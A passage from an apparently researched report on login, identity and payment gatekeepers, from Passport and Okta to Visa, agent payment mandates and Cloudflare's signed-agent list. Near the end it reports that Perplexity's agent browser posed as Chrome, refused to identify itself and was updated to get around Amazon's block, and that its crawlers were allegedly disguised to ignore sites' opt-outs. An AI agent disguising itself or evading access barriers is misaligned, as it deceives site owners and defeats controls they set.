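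eBay and the job site Monster.com did join, and they found it easy enough to leave. Monster dropped Passport in October 2004. In late December eBay announced that it would stop accepting Passport in January and rely on its own login, according to HeraldNet's *Microsoft bails on Passport* (2004). A website can run its own password form cheaply, so Microsoft was offering a convenience and had little to threaten websites with.

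Sun Microsystems and about 30 other companies also set up a rival, the Liberty Alliance. It wrote specifications for federation, in which organizations accept logins from one another and no single company holds all the accounts. The alliance's president, Michael Barrett of American Express, told IT World Canada that some parties would never trust a single central source of identity, and that by the end of 2002 nobody was talking about Passport. Barrett was not a neutral source, and eBay kept Passport for two more years. The analyst Kobielus (2004) wrote that SAML 2.0, a login standard due in 2005, incorporated most of the alliance's core specifications. Companies still use SAML for workplace logins.

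Regulators played a smaller part. EPIC's *Microsoft Passport Investigation Docket* records that the privacy group and a coalition of consumer groups complained about Passport to the US Federal Trade Commission in the summer of 2001. In August 2002 the FTC (2002) voted 5-0 to accept a settlement. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2002) lists the allegations, including that Microsoft misrepresented how well it protected users' personal information. The settlement required Microsoft to run a proper security program and have an independent expert review it every two years. It may have damaged trust in Passport, but it concerned deception. Microsoft remained free to recruit websites and didn't have to open the service to rivals.

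Websites may also have had little use for Passport, no matter who owned it. Directions on Microsoft (2006) blamed its failure on privacy concerns and on other companies' indifference or hostility. In 2007, Microsoft was offering websites Passport's successor for free, but Directions on Microsoft still saw no clear sign of significant demand for a login run by another company.

### Google, Facebook and Apple buttons

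OpenID, a proposed open standard, was meant to let people use an account from one website to log in to many others. By late 2008 Microsoft was preparing to let its users log in elsewhere with OpenID, but it wouldn't accept OpenID logins from other providers. AOL, Google and Yahoo had taken similar approaches, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Limited Support for Identity Standard* (2008). Each of these companies wanted to issue identities that others would accept, so many companies issued OpenID identities but few large websites accepted them.

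Facebook began offering its login to other websites in the same year. People clicked a familiar button to log in, and websites could also get information such as a user's list of friends. Google later promoted a similar button, and Apple followed in 2019. Google's login uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a newer standard built on OAuth. Any company can issue OIDC logins, but each website still decides which issuers get a button, and it has little reason to add one that few visitors use.

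Single sign-on is common on large websites and rare on small ones. In June 2023, 351 of the 1,000 most popular websites offered it. Just over 45,000 of the million most popular offer it, or about 5%, according to Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OrionLink*.

Of those 351 large websites, 276 accepted Google's login, 213 Facebook's, 155 Apple's and 25 Microsoft's. The websites had 988 login buttons in total, nearly three each. A website with three buttons and its own password form can drop one provider without shutting out most of its users, which gives it some protection against the toll merchants feared from Passport.

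Other studies found different shares because they counted different things. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) examined the 100,000 most popular websites for passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device. Of the websites that supported passkeys and offered login through another company, 70–75% offered Google, 15–18% Microsoft and 8–12% Apple. A website could count as supporting passkeys because it accepted Google's login, which raises Google's share, and the comparison left out Facebook.

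The number of buttons also doesn't show which ones people click. *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions* (2023) asked 200 people how they would log in. Of the 110 who preferred single sign-on, 81% chose Google, 10% Facebook and 9% Apple. Participants often said they were already logged in to Gmail or another Google service, and 76% of all participants used Google daily. Google seems to lead in logins largely because people already use its other services.

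### What a login provider can do to websites and apps

Apple used its control of the App Store to promote its login. Under a rule it announced in 2019, an iPhone app that offered Google's or Facebook's login generally had to offer Apple's as well. Apps that used only their own accounts were exempt. The rule had a privacy benefit, because Apple's login let people hide their email address, but it also got Apple's login into apps alongside its rivals' without Apple having to persuade each developer. In January 2024 Apple relaxed the rule to let apps offer another login with similar privacy protections instead, so it could evidently have protected users' privacy without requiring its own product.

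A provider can also withdraw access. In September 2020, during a legal dispute with Apple, the game company Epic told players that they would soon be unable to use Apple's login for their Epic accounts. Epic said shortly afterward that Apple had granted an indefinite extension, but it still had to ask players to update their email addresses and passwords so that they wouldn't lose their accounts.

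Facebook's best-known restriction involved data that came with its platform. In January 2013, it stopped Vine, Twitter's new video app, from helping users find their Facebook friends. Until 2018, Facebook also had a policy against giving such access to apps that copied its main functions. The FTC challenged this conduct in 2020, but a US judge dismissed that part of the case in 2021. He held that a company may generally refuse to deal with its competitors, and that these refusals were too old for the court to act on.

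Vine could let people log in without Facebook, but it could get their friend lists only from Facebook. TikTok later accepted Facebook logins and still grew into one of Facebook's main competitors. So the login by itself doesn't seem to have given Facebook control of the market.

Login providers can also learn who visits other companies' websites. Westers, Mayer and Jannett (2026), in *Single Sign-On Privacy*, scanned the start pages of the million most popular websites. They found about 11,000 cases in which a page contacted a login provider and let it identify the visitor before the visitor had clicked anything. Facebook accounted for 43% of these cases and Google for 36%. When told of the problem, Facebook replied that it wasn't a privacy or security concern, and Google said the requests were essential for logging in with one tap. A newer browser interface prevented 3,379 of Google's 4,023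 cases, which suggests that most of them weren't essential.

Websites can reduce their dependence on each provider by using an identity broker, a service that connects them to many providers. A website can then add Apple or drop Facebook without rewriting its own software. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of websites with single sign-on use a broker. But the website then has to rely on the broker instead, and the broker can see who logs in where.

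Fang and colleagues built a prototype in which the broker passes on encrypted data without learning users' real identities. Logging in took about 2.1 seconds, compared with half a second through an ordinary broker. The design assumes that the broker follows the rules, so it protects against a broker that tries to identify users from the data it handles, but not against one that breaks the rules.

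### Okta's growth alongside Microsoft

In the workplace, Microsoft started from a much stronger position because many companies already used its Active Directory, introduced with Windows 2000. When Microsoft made what is now Entra ID generally available in 2013, companies that bought its online office software also got the basic version of the service.

Two former Salesforce employees, Todd McKinnon and Frederic Kerrest, founded Okta in 2009, when companies were starting to use web applications from many sellers. Okta built ready-made connections to these applications, often using the SAML standard and later OIDC. An application that supports SAML can accept logins from either Okta or Microsoft, so Okta didn't have to persuade each seller to build a custom connection.

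Customers could also keep Active Directory, because Okta could read the accounts there and use them for logins to other companies' applications. Okta is now trying something similar with agents by supporting identities that customers keep at Ping or Oracle.

Okta's revenue was about $160 million in the financial year before it went public in 2017. In the three months to 31 October 2026 it was $834 million, up 12.4% from a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Okta Shares Fall 9% After Mixed Fiscal 2027 Fourth-Quarter Outlook*, 2026). Part of the growth since 2017 came from buying Auth0, which provides logins for other companies' customers, in 2021. Okta also relies on resellers and consultants, who took part in all 20 of its largest deals that quarter (Alspach, *Okta Sees ‘Breakout Quarter’ With Partners Amid Agentic Identity Push*, 2026). Bundling saves Microsoft some of that selling effort.

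Microsoft's revenue from Entra ID alone isn't public. The closest figure is for its Enterprise Mobility and Security suite, which earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in the UK. That is 30% to 45% of Okta's worldwide revenue, which is about $3.3 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. However, the suite also includes products that have little to do with login.

Market shares are even less certain. Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* notes that in the CMA's initial evidence, Microsoft had more than 70% of the market for several of its digital products, but it gives no separate figure for identity products.

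Research firms rate Microsoft's identity product highly, so customers don't appear to use it only because it comes with the office suite. In 2025 Gartner ranked both companies among the leaders in access management for the ninth year running, according to Okta (2025) and Microsoft. In 2026 Forrester gave Microsoft its highest scores for both current product and strategy in workforce identity, Microsoft (2026) reported. These rankings measure suppliers' products and plans, so they don't show how many customers would have paid extra for Entra ID.

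Okta's growth shows that an independent company can build a large business even when its main competitor already holds most customers' accounts. However, Okta might have grown faster without Microsoft's bundle.

### Why single sign-on often costs extra

Many software companies include single sign-on only in their more expensive plans. Critics call the extra charge the "SSO tax". It usually goes to the application's seller, so a firm may pay Okta for its identity service and then pay the maker of its design software more to accept Okta's login.

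*Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024), a study by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, drew on focus groups and discussions with suppliers, consultants and small firms. Some small firms were put off by the higher price per user, and some by having to pay for a minimum number of users that exceeded their staff. Many businesses kept track of access in spreadsheets instead. CISA doesn't estimate how often sellers charge extra for single sign-on, or how much.

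Suppose a software company has 2,000 users at one large firm and another 2,000 spread across small firms. The large firm values the basic software at $15 per user a month and single sign-on at another $15. The small firms value them at $10 and $2. Single sign-on costs the seller $1 per user, and its other costs don't depend on the plan:

| Pricing | Who gets single sign-on | Monthly profit before other costs |
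|---|---|---:|
| $12 for everyone, with single sign-on | Everyone | $44,000 |
| $30 for everyone, with single sign-on | The large firm | $58,000 |
| Basic plan at $10, single sign-on plan at $25 | The large firm | $68,000 |

The seller earns most by offering two plans. At $25, the large firm does equally well with single sign-on or the basic plan, so it is just willing to pay for single sign-on. The small firms choose the basic plan, even though single sign-on is worth twice as much to them as it costs to provide. The seller withholds this safety feature from them to give the large firm a reason to pay more.

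A minimum number of users makes the price increase larger for small firms. If the $25 plan requires payment for at least 25 users, a firm with ten employees would pay $625 a month instead of $100.

The sellers CISA spoke to thought the price was justified, and said that tiered plans suit customers with different budgets. Without the surcharge, the seller in the example might raise its basic price, but it could also set prices by customer size. If it charged small firms $12 and the large firm $30, and included single sign-on for both, it would earn $80,000. A limit on users per company could probably stop the large firm from buying many small accounts instead.

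CISA recommended that sellers offer single sign-on outside premium packages and lower the minimum number of users. It also suggested that small firms share licenses through the outside companies that manage their computers. A lower price wouldn't remove every obstacle, because small firms often lacked the staff to set up single sign-on, and even experienced users found the instructions incomplete or wrong.

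CISA described the market for single sign-on services as highly competitive, but competition between identity providers can't remove a charge that an application's seller imposes. Some applications accept Google's or Microsoft's login on a cheaper plan but charge extra for a SAML connection to another provider. That surcharge gives small firms a reason to choose Google or Microsoft.

### What agents need beyond a login

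The surcharge could easily return with agents. If a software company puts separate agent identities or narrow permissions in its premium plan, a small firm may let its agents share an employee's account instead.

Outside websites may also be able to refuse an agent's identity as freely as they refused Passport, at least if they can do without the customers the agent brings. The firm's own applications could accept agent identities from several suppliers, as they already do for employees. Fang and colleagues expect the Model Context Protocol to increase demand for identity brokers, which could make it easier to connect agents from different suppliers.

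Websites can easily accept logins from several companies, such as Google and Apple, because a login only confirms who someone is. The website then decides what that person may do. Agents need narrow permissions as well as a confirmed identity.

The login standards never included a common way to describe such permissions across services. OAuth lets an application request a named permission, but each service chooses the names and decides what they mean. A permission called "create expense entry" could allow an agent to edit old entries in one ledger but not in another.

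The example firm also can't refuse AWS's permission system the way eBay refused Passport, because its ledger is already on AWS. Okta grew by confirming employees' identities to applications that made their own decisions about access. To succeed as Okta did, an independent supplier of agents' permissions would also need to influence those decisions.

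## What happened with payment cards

Few shops can afford to refuse Visa, though online shops could refuse Microsoft's Passport and lose little. Like Passport, card networks vouch for strangers, but they also promise that the shop will be paid and set the rules for who bears the loss when something goes wrong. A firm that deals with another company's agent wants similar assurances, so cards may be a better guide than logins to what happens when a few companies supply those assurances.

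### How a card lets strangers trade

Suppose a shopper buys a $100 pair of shoes in a town she has never visited. The shop doesn't know whether she can pay, and she doesn't know whether the shop is honest. A card payment adds two parties, the bank that issued her card and the shop's bank, known as the acquirer. A network such as Visa connects the two banks.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2024) against Visa sets out the steps in a card payment. The shop sends a request to its bank, which passes it through the network to the shopper's bank. That bank checks her balance, looks for signs of fraud, puts a hold on the money and approves the payment. This usually takes seconds. The banks move the money later, after Visa has worked out what each owes the others for the day.

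The shop doesn't need to know anything about the shopper because it relies on the network's payment guarantee. If the shoes fall apart, she can dispute the payment, and her bank may take the money back from the shop's bank. If a thief uses her credit card, US law limits her loss to $50, though she can lose more on a debit card if she reports the theft late. The shop or her bank bears the rest. Visa writes the rules for this risk, but according to the U.S. Department of Justice, it never bears the loss.

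Shops also have to trust thousands of banks they have never heard of. The networks solved this by requiring any shop that accepts their cards to accept them from every bank. This helps small banks, because a card from a village credit union works as widely as one from JPMorgan Chase. But Visa also required shops that took its credit cards to take its debit cards, which helped it expand quickly in debit. It dropped that requirement in a settlement in the early 2000s.

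A newer settlement may loosen the rule further. Under the terms the networks and merchants' lawyers announced in November 2025, shops could refuse whole categories of card, such as premium credit cards with expensive rewards. A judge gave preliminary approval in June 2026 despite dozens of objections, according to Law360's *$200B Visa, Mastercard Swipe-Fee Deal Gets Initial Approval*. *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* (Adams, 2026) reported that retailers' lobbyists complained within hours and that analysts expected an appeal.

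### Where the money goes in a $100 purchase

The shop's bank pays the shopper's bank an interchange fee. For debit cards from US banks with at least $10 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve caps this fee at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. Banks that meet its fraud-prevention standards may add one cent, so they can charge at most 27 cents on a $100 purchase.

Visa charges both banks as well. The Justice Department put these charges at over $7 billion a year on US debit cards. Americans spend more than $4 trillion a year by debit card, and Visa handles over 60% of the transactions. If it also handles 60% of the spending, its fees average about 29 cents per $100.

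Suppose the shop's bank pays all of Visa's fee and charges 20 cents for its own work:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---:|
| The shopper's account pays | $100.00 |
| Her bank keeps the interchange fee | $0.27 |
| Visa receives | $0.29 |
| The shop's bank keeps | $0.20 |
| The shop receives | $99.24 |

The US has no such cap for credit cards, and interchange on a $100 purchase is often around $2. The shop then receives about $97.50, and the shopper's bank can return part of the interchange to her as cashback or air miles.

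The cap on debit card fees may fall. On 26 October 2026 a federal appeals court told the Federal Reserve to rewrite the cap because it lets banks recover costs, such as labor and technology, that the law doesn't allow, according to KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026). The ruling takes effect only after the Federal Reserve has had a chance to appeal. Pizzolato (2026) reported in *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo have the most to lose from a lower cap.

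### Why the shop pays and the shopper doesn't

A card network is a two-sided platform, with one price for shoppers and another for shops. The economists Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, worked out how a monopoly platform would set its two prices:

```
(p_B + p_S - c) / (p_B + p_S)  =  1 / (η_B + η_S)

p_B / η_B  =  p_S / η_S
```

For each payment, the platform charges the buyer p_B and the seller p_S, and its own cost is c. The elasticities η_B and η_S (η is the Greek letter eta) measure sensitivity to price. η_B is roughly the percentage of card-using buyers who give up the card when p_B rises by 1%, and η_S is roughly the percentage of card-accepting sellers who stop accepting it when p_S rises by 1%.

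The top line sets the total price by the ordinary monopoly rule, under which the markup is larger when customers are less likely to leave. The bottom line divides that total between the two sides, and the side with the higher elasticity pays more. This counterintuitive result arises because elasticity measures the response to a percentage change, and 1% of a high price is more cents than 1% of a low one.

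If the platform charges buyers one cent less and sellers one cent more, it earns the same on each payment but gains some buyers and loses some sellers. The number of payments rises as long as the share of buyers gained is larger than the share of sellers lost. The platform should keep shifting the price until one more cent would drive away the same share of either side, which is the condition in the bottom line.

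For example, suppose the benefit of paying by card instead of cash varies evenly among shoppers from nothing to 70 cents, and among shops from nothing to $1.40. Each payment costs the platform 30 cents. Its best prices are then 10 cents for the shopper and 80 cents for the shop:

| Split of the same 90-cent total | Shoppers who want to use the card | Shops that accept it | Purchases paid by card |
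|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 cents each | 36% | 68% | 24% |
| 10 cents from the shopper, 80 from the shop | 86% | 43% | 37% |

The platform handles about 50% more payments without changing its total price. If some shoppers preferred cash, the platform might even pay them to use the card, as banks do with cashback.

Lopsided prices therefore don't prove that a platform is abusing its power. In this example, even a public platform run to do the most good while covering its 30-cent cost would charge the shops all 30 cents. The 90-cent total is the sign of monopoly. Shops also don't always pay more than cardholders. Rochet and Tirole listed one type of debit card that gave shops the favorable terms and made its profit from cardholders.

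The result depends on shops charging everyone the same price. If a shop added its 80 cents to the bill of every card user, the shopper would pay 90 cents either way. Networks have often banned such surcharges, and Rochet and Tirole noted that shops seldom added them even where allowed.

Competition between networks weakens a network's power over whichever side has an alternative. If most American Express customers also carry a Visa card, a shop can refuse American Express and still make the sale. Likewise, if the example firm's agents carried credentials from several issuers, a website could refuse the most expensive one. If each agent had only one credential, the website would have to accept that issuer's terms or lose the order.

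### How security gave the networks more control

In 2006 the largest card companies founded a council to maintain PCI DSS, a common standard for protecting card numbers. Shops' contracts require them to follow it. A small shop can avoid most of the work of complying by letting a payment company such as Stripe handle the numbers. But the payment company then stores the card numbers of the shop's customers, and the shop has to get them moved if it wants to switch to another company.

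The networks also change behavior by changing who pays for fraud. From October 2015, a US shop whose terminal couldn't read chips generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Before that, the card's issuer usually bore it. Shops bought millions of new terminals. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Criminals shifted towards online fraud, where a chip in the card doesn't help.

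For online purchases, the card networks offer a check called 3-D Secure, in which the shopper's bank confirms her identity, for example through its app. Once the bank has done so, it usually bears any loss from fraud instead of the shop. But some customers abandon the purchase at this extra step.

A network could use the same method with agents by making shops bear the losses from any agent that lacks a credential the network recognizes. Shops would soon demand that credential. The switch to chip cards shows that this method can make payments much safer, and that a network can make other companies pay for the equipment.

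A payment token is a substitute for a card number, unlike an access token, which states what an agent may do. A thief who steals a payment token from a phone or a shop's database can do little with it elsewhere. But the token has to be converted back into the real number before the bank can approve the payment, and the card networks gained control of that conversion, which their rivals needed.

Almost all banks that issued Mastercard debit cards left this to Mastercard, according to The Hill's *FTC orders Mastercard to not block use of competing debit payment networks*. The FTC alleged that Mastercard then used its control to keep online payments from rivals that might have charged less. The law firm Goodwin (2023) explained that Mastercard converted tokens for rival networks when a shopper paid with a phone in a store, but not when the shopper paid online. This makes it hard to argue that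 sharing the card numbers was unsafe in itself.

In December 2022 the FTC ordered Mastercard to give rival networks the card numbers they need, and approved the final order in 2023. BNN Bloomberg's *Mastercard ordered by FTC to let rivals use its customer data* reported that the order also stops Mastercard from blocking other companies' token services. Mastercard said its practices had been lawful and always given shops a choice.

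Rival networks may need more than the card number. The payments company Fiserv asked the FTC to make Mastercard also tell them whether a token had passed Mastercard's security checks. Without that information, a shopper's bank might see a payment from a rival network as riskier and decline it. An independent supplier of agent controls could have the same problem if a large cloud company let it see an agent's requests but not the results of the company's own checks.

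### The Justice Department's case against Visa

The Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024, alleging that it had illegally monopolized debit payments. As part of the case, the department says that rivals can't effectively compete for online payments that use tokens, and that only a tiny fraction of these payments ran on an unaffiliated network in 2023. Rivals are shut out of other payments for different reasons, for instance because the shopper's bank hasn't switched on their service. Visa estimates that about 45% of its in-store debit payments can't go to another network.

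The department alleges that Visa uses these captive payments to win the rest. In its example, a restaurant takes 100 Visa debit payments a day, and a rival could handle 50 of them. Visa charges 25 cents per payment if it gets all 100, and 50 cents if it doesn't:

```
all 100 to Visa:             100 × $0.25  =  $25
50 to Visa, 50 to a rival:    50 × $0.50  =  $25  +  the rival's fees
```

The rival would have to charge nothing just to match Visa. According to the department, Visa has such contracts with more than 180 of its largest merchants and acquirers, covering over 75% of its debit volume. Similarly, an independent control has to compete with one in Microsoft's bundle that adds nothing to the bill.

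Visa also allegedly paid possible competitors not to compete with it. It saw Apple as a threat because Apple already had relationships with both shoppers and shops. Apple agreed not to build a payment system meant to compete with Visa's, and in return it received lower fees and payments worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023.

Fraud detection improves with data, which favors large networks. According to the complaint, Visa claimed internally that smaller networks couldn't match its speed and accuracy because it sees more transactions. The department sees this advantage as another result of Visa keeping its rivals small. Even if the department is right, a shop that switches to a smaller network today might pay lower fees but suffer more fraud. A company that monitors millions of agents could have a similar advantage in noticing unusual behavior.

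PYMNTS's *Visa Responds to DOJ Debit Card Complaint* reported that Visa called the lawsuit "meritless" and said customers choose Visa for its reliability and fraud protection. Visa also described debit as a growing market with many competitors.

In court, Visa argued that the department had defined the market too narrowly by leaving out direct transfers between banks. It also objected that the department hadn't accused it of pricing below cost. This matters because courts are usually reluctant to punish discounts that still make a profit, and 25 cents is far above the cost of one more payment, which a former Visa finance chief described as small. But in the restaurant example, the rival loses because of the 50-cent penalty price, no matter how much profit Visa makes at 25 cents.

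Judge Koeltl (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, refused to dismiss the case. At that stage he had to assume the department's factual claims were true, so his ruling doesn't show that they are. Visa and the department have until 29 January 2027 to gather evidence, and a trial looks likely in 2028, according to Payments Dive. An outside lawyer, Stephen Aschettino, told Payments Dive that whoever wins the argument about market definition will win the case. He put the chance of a settlement before trial above 50%.

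### Rules and public systems that changed the market

Congress had already tried to give shops a choice of network. Since 2012, US debit cards have had to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, and the shop or its bank may choose between them. Visa's share of debit spending fell from about 63% in 2011 to about 56% in 2012 but recovered within a few years. The department attributes the recovery to Visa's contracts.

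In October 2022 the Federal Reserve clarified that the choice must exist online too, effective in 2023. To comply, JPMorgan Chase wanted to add the Pulse network to its Visa cards. The cards already carried one rival network, but it couldn't yet handle the online payments. Visa executives worried that the unaffiliated networks would undercut Visa on more than 60% of this online volume. Visa's contract with Chase barred a second rival network, and Visa granted only a short exception, on condition that Chase also sign an agreement about where it sent payments. The rule put a second network on each card but didn't remove the financial penalty for using it.

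Since December 2015, the European Union has capped interchange fees on most consumer cards at 0.2% for debit and 0.3% for credit, so a bank earns at most €0.30 in interchange on a €100 credit card purchase. The caps sharply reduced the fees banks received but did not limit the networks' own fees. The UK kept similar caps after leaving the EU. British shops had no good alternative to Visa or Mastercard, and the UK's Payment Systems Regulator found in 2025 that the two networks had raised their core fees by at least 25% in real terms since 2017.

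Brazil's central bank launched an alternative to cards, the instant payment system Pix, in November 2020. It required every large bank to join, so nearly all account holders could use Pix from the start. Individuals pay nothing for ordinary transfers. In 2022 economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated that Pix cost shops about 0.22% of a purchase, compared with more than 1% for debit cards. By 2024 Brazilians were making more payments with Pix than with credit and debit cards combined.

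Pix didn't begin with all the protections of a card. Scammers took advantage of payments that arrive within seconds, and the central bank had to create a procedure for returning stolen money and reduce payment limits at night. The Justice Department leaves bank transfers out of its definition of Visa's market partly because they lack a card's guarantees and dispute process, but Pix suggests that shoppers will use bank transfers instead of cards if nearly everyone accepts them.

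The National Payments Corporation of India, a company owned mainly by banks, has operated India's system, UPI, since 2016. Customers of any participating bank can pay through any approved app, and since 2020 shops have paid no fee on ordinary UPI payments from a bank account. Yet two apps, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, came to handle more than 80% of payments. In 2020 the operator announced that no app should handle more than 30%. It has postponed the deadline for existing apps twice, most recently to 31 December 2026, because enforcing the limit would turn tens of millions of people away from the apps they use.

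UPI's shared system kept PhonePe and Google from charging shops the way Visa does, and a user can switch apps without changing banks. But an app earns almost nothing from each payment, so only companies that can afford years of losses, or earn money in other ways, are likely to grow large. A free open standard for agent identities could likewise leave a few companies supplying the software everyone uses.

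### When an agent pays

The example firm wants an agent to buy printer paper from an outside shop. It shouldn't give the agent its card number, for the same reason that it shouldn't give the invoice agent an employee's login. Payment and AI companies announced several ways to avoid this in 2025:

| System | Announced | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | April | A payment token for the agent, with limits set by the cardholder |
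| Mastercard Agent Pay | April | A payment token tied to the agent and the cardholder's consent |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | September | A signed statement of what the agent may buy |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | September | A payment token limited to one shop, an amount and a period |

Google calls the signed statement a mandate. A simplified one for the printer paper might be:

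```
buyer:        example firm
agent:        supplies-agent-3
may buy:      printer paper
at most:      $100
valid until:  Friday, 17:00
signature:    (made with the firm's secret key)
```

The agent takes the mandate to a shop, which returns a signed offer with the exact goods and price. Software then compares the offer with the mandate. An offer of $112 fails, and if someone changes the limit to $1,000, the mandate's signature no longer matches. When a person is available, they can approve and sign the final offer instead. Either way, the signed documents record what the buyer allowed.

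A mandate works only if someone checks it and can stop the payment. Any network or bank could in principle check a mandate in an open format. If the limit exists only in a network's token system, a rival network can't enforce it without that network's help. Rivals had the same difficulty with Mastercard. The FTC order and the Visa case may therefore affect who can control agents' spending, although they concern debit cards. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what the software may do.

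Even a well-enforced mandate can't prevent every bad purchase. The agent could stay within its limits and still spend $95 on paper that doesn't fit the firm's printers. The firm would then probably have to pay unless the shop accepted a return. If the shop sends the wrong goods, the firm should be able to dispute the charge just as it would if a person had placed the order.

The hardest case is an agent that exceeds its instructions and still completes the payment. Under the Federal Reserve's rules for debit payments, a consumer who lets someone else use their card is generally liable even if that person spends more than agreed, until the consumer tells the bank to stop. How far this applies to software isn't settled. The rules don't protect business accounts, so the example firm would depend on its contracts.

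PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) pointed out that a bank may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. A mandate could supply that evidence. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agent protocols can prove technical permission without establishing who is legally responsible. Card networks' rules settle many such questions before anyone goes to court. If they also settle them for agents' purchases, Visa and Mastercard will again decide how other companies split the losses.

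Adoption still seems to be early, though reliable counts are scarce. In December 2025 Visa reported that agents had completed only hundreds of purchases. According to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026), many shoppers still wanted to make the final click themselves in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reported that Mastercard's digital chief, Pablo Fourez, expects people to gain confidence in agents through use before giving them wider authority.

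Meanwhile, the card networks are setting standards. Visa and Mastercard have both released products for managing the risks of agents, and they are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way for businesses to check an agent's identity, according to Adams (2026), *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*.

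## Who decides which agents outside services will accept

A shared way to check an agent's identity doesn't oblige anyone to deal with the agent. When the example firm's agent tries to buy printer paper, a shop can recognize it and still turn it away. An agent is useful only where shops, websites and business software accept it. Few of the businesses behind these services have time to investigate each operator (the company that runs the agent), so they prefer agents that someone they know has vouched for.

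### What a place on an approved list is worth

Suppose an operator wants 1,000 shops to accept its agent, and persuading each shop takes $200 of staff time. Joining an approved list saves the operator up to $10,000 if 50 of the shops rely on it, and up to $160,000 if 800 do. More operators then apply to join the list with 800 shops, and as it grows, it attracts more shops. A second list with equally careful checks but only 50 shops would offer little to operators or shops.

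Whoever keeps the leading list could use it against competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. Suppose two agents each cost $5 per user a month to run, and competition keeps the price near $5. If one of them can't get onto the list and has to spend another $2 per user persuading shops one at a time to accept it, the other can charge almost $7. Unlike a price war, this strategy needn't lose the listed company money at the start, and it works even if the competitor survives.

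Whoever keeps the list gains in this way only if they sell agents themselves or have a deal with a company that does. Otherwise they have good reason to admit every honest operator, because a fuller list is more useful to shops.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Websites have long recognized automated visitors by their network address or by the user-agent string, a line of text in which a program gives its name. Neither is reliable, because any program can copy another's name and agents from many companies may share one cloud provider's addresses. Web Bot Auth, a proposed open standard that Cloudflare helped write, identifies them by digital signatures instead.

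The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed place on its own website. Each time the agent contacts a shop, its software adds a signed statement, which in simplified form might be:

```
for:        paper shop
operator:   supplies-agent company
key:        key 7
created:    10:00:00
expires:    10:01:00
purpose:    web-bot-auth
signature:  (made with the operator's secret key)
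```

The shop looks up the published key and checks the signature. A thief who copied the statement couldn't use it at another shop, because the signature covers the shop's name, or anywhere after 10:01. The shop then applies its own rule. For example, the shop might let signed agents fill a basket but ask a person to confirm the payment, and give unsigned visitors a puzzle to solve.

The signature proves only that the request came from someone with the operator's secret key. The shop still doesn't know which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed, so the payment companies have separate protocols for purchases.

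Anyone can create a key without paying or asking permission. That keeps the standard from favoring a particular company, but it also makes a signature weak evidence that an operator is trustworthy. A fraudster whom the shop has blocked can register a new website for a few dollars and publish a new key within minutes. A careful shop will therefore treat an unknown operator's signature with nearly as much suspicion as no signature at all. To trust the operator, the shop needs to know how it has behaved elsewhere, so a company that tracks operators across thousands of sites can gain an advantage even though the standard doesn't favor it.

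### Cloudflare's signed agents

Cloudflare filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites, by its own estimate. In August 2025 it introduced a category called signed agents. Operators submit their keys, Cloudflare decides whether to include them, and its customers can then write rules for the whole category. The first group included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose and two companies that rent out browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. It also included Cloudflare's own browser service, which could benefit if Cloudflare kept competitors off the list.

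A developer who blogs as Positive Blue argued in *The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers* that operators shouldn't have to register with one company before their agents can use the web, since any website can look up a published key.

Cloudflare answered that website owners decide whom to admit and that anyone can use the standard. In October 2025 it also proposed a common format for lists of agents, so that other organizations could publish their own and each website could choose which to trust. This is a good answer to concerns about the standard, but many owners of small websites probably never change their security settings, so Cloudflare in effect decides for them. Competing lists would help only if websites' security software could load them as easily as Cloudflare's list.

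An earlier dispute shows why such a list is useful and why it worries people. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new websites that asked all bots to stay away, and found that the AI search company Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents. It concluded that Perplexity was disguising its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. Cloudflare also decided the penalty itself, removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots and beginning to block the disguised traffic. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken requests on behalf of individual users for crawling, and had blamed it for another company's traffic.

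### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity also makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a shopper asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The Assistant works inside the shopper's own Amazon account.

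Amazon's lawyer set out the history in an October 2025 letter, Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist*. In 2024 Perplexity had placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts it managed itself, and stopped when Amazon objected. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet, which presented itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon sued on 4 November.

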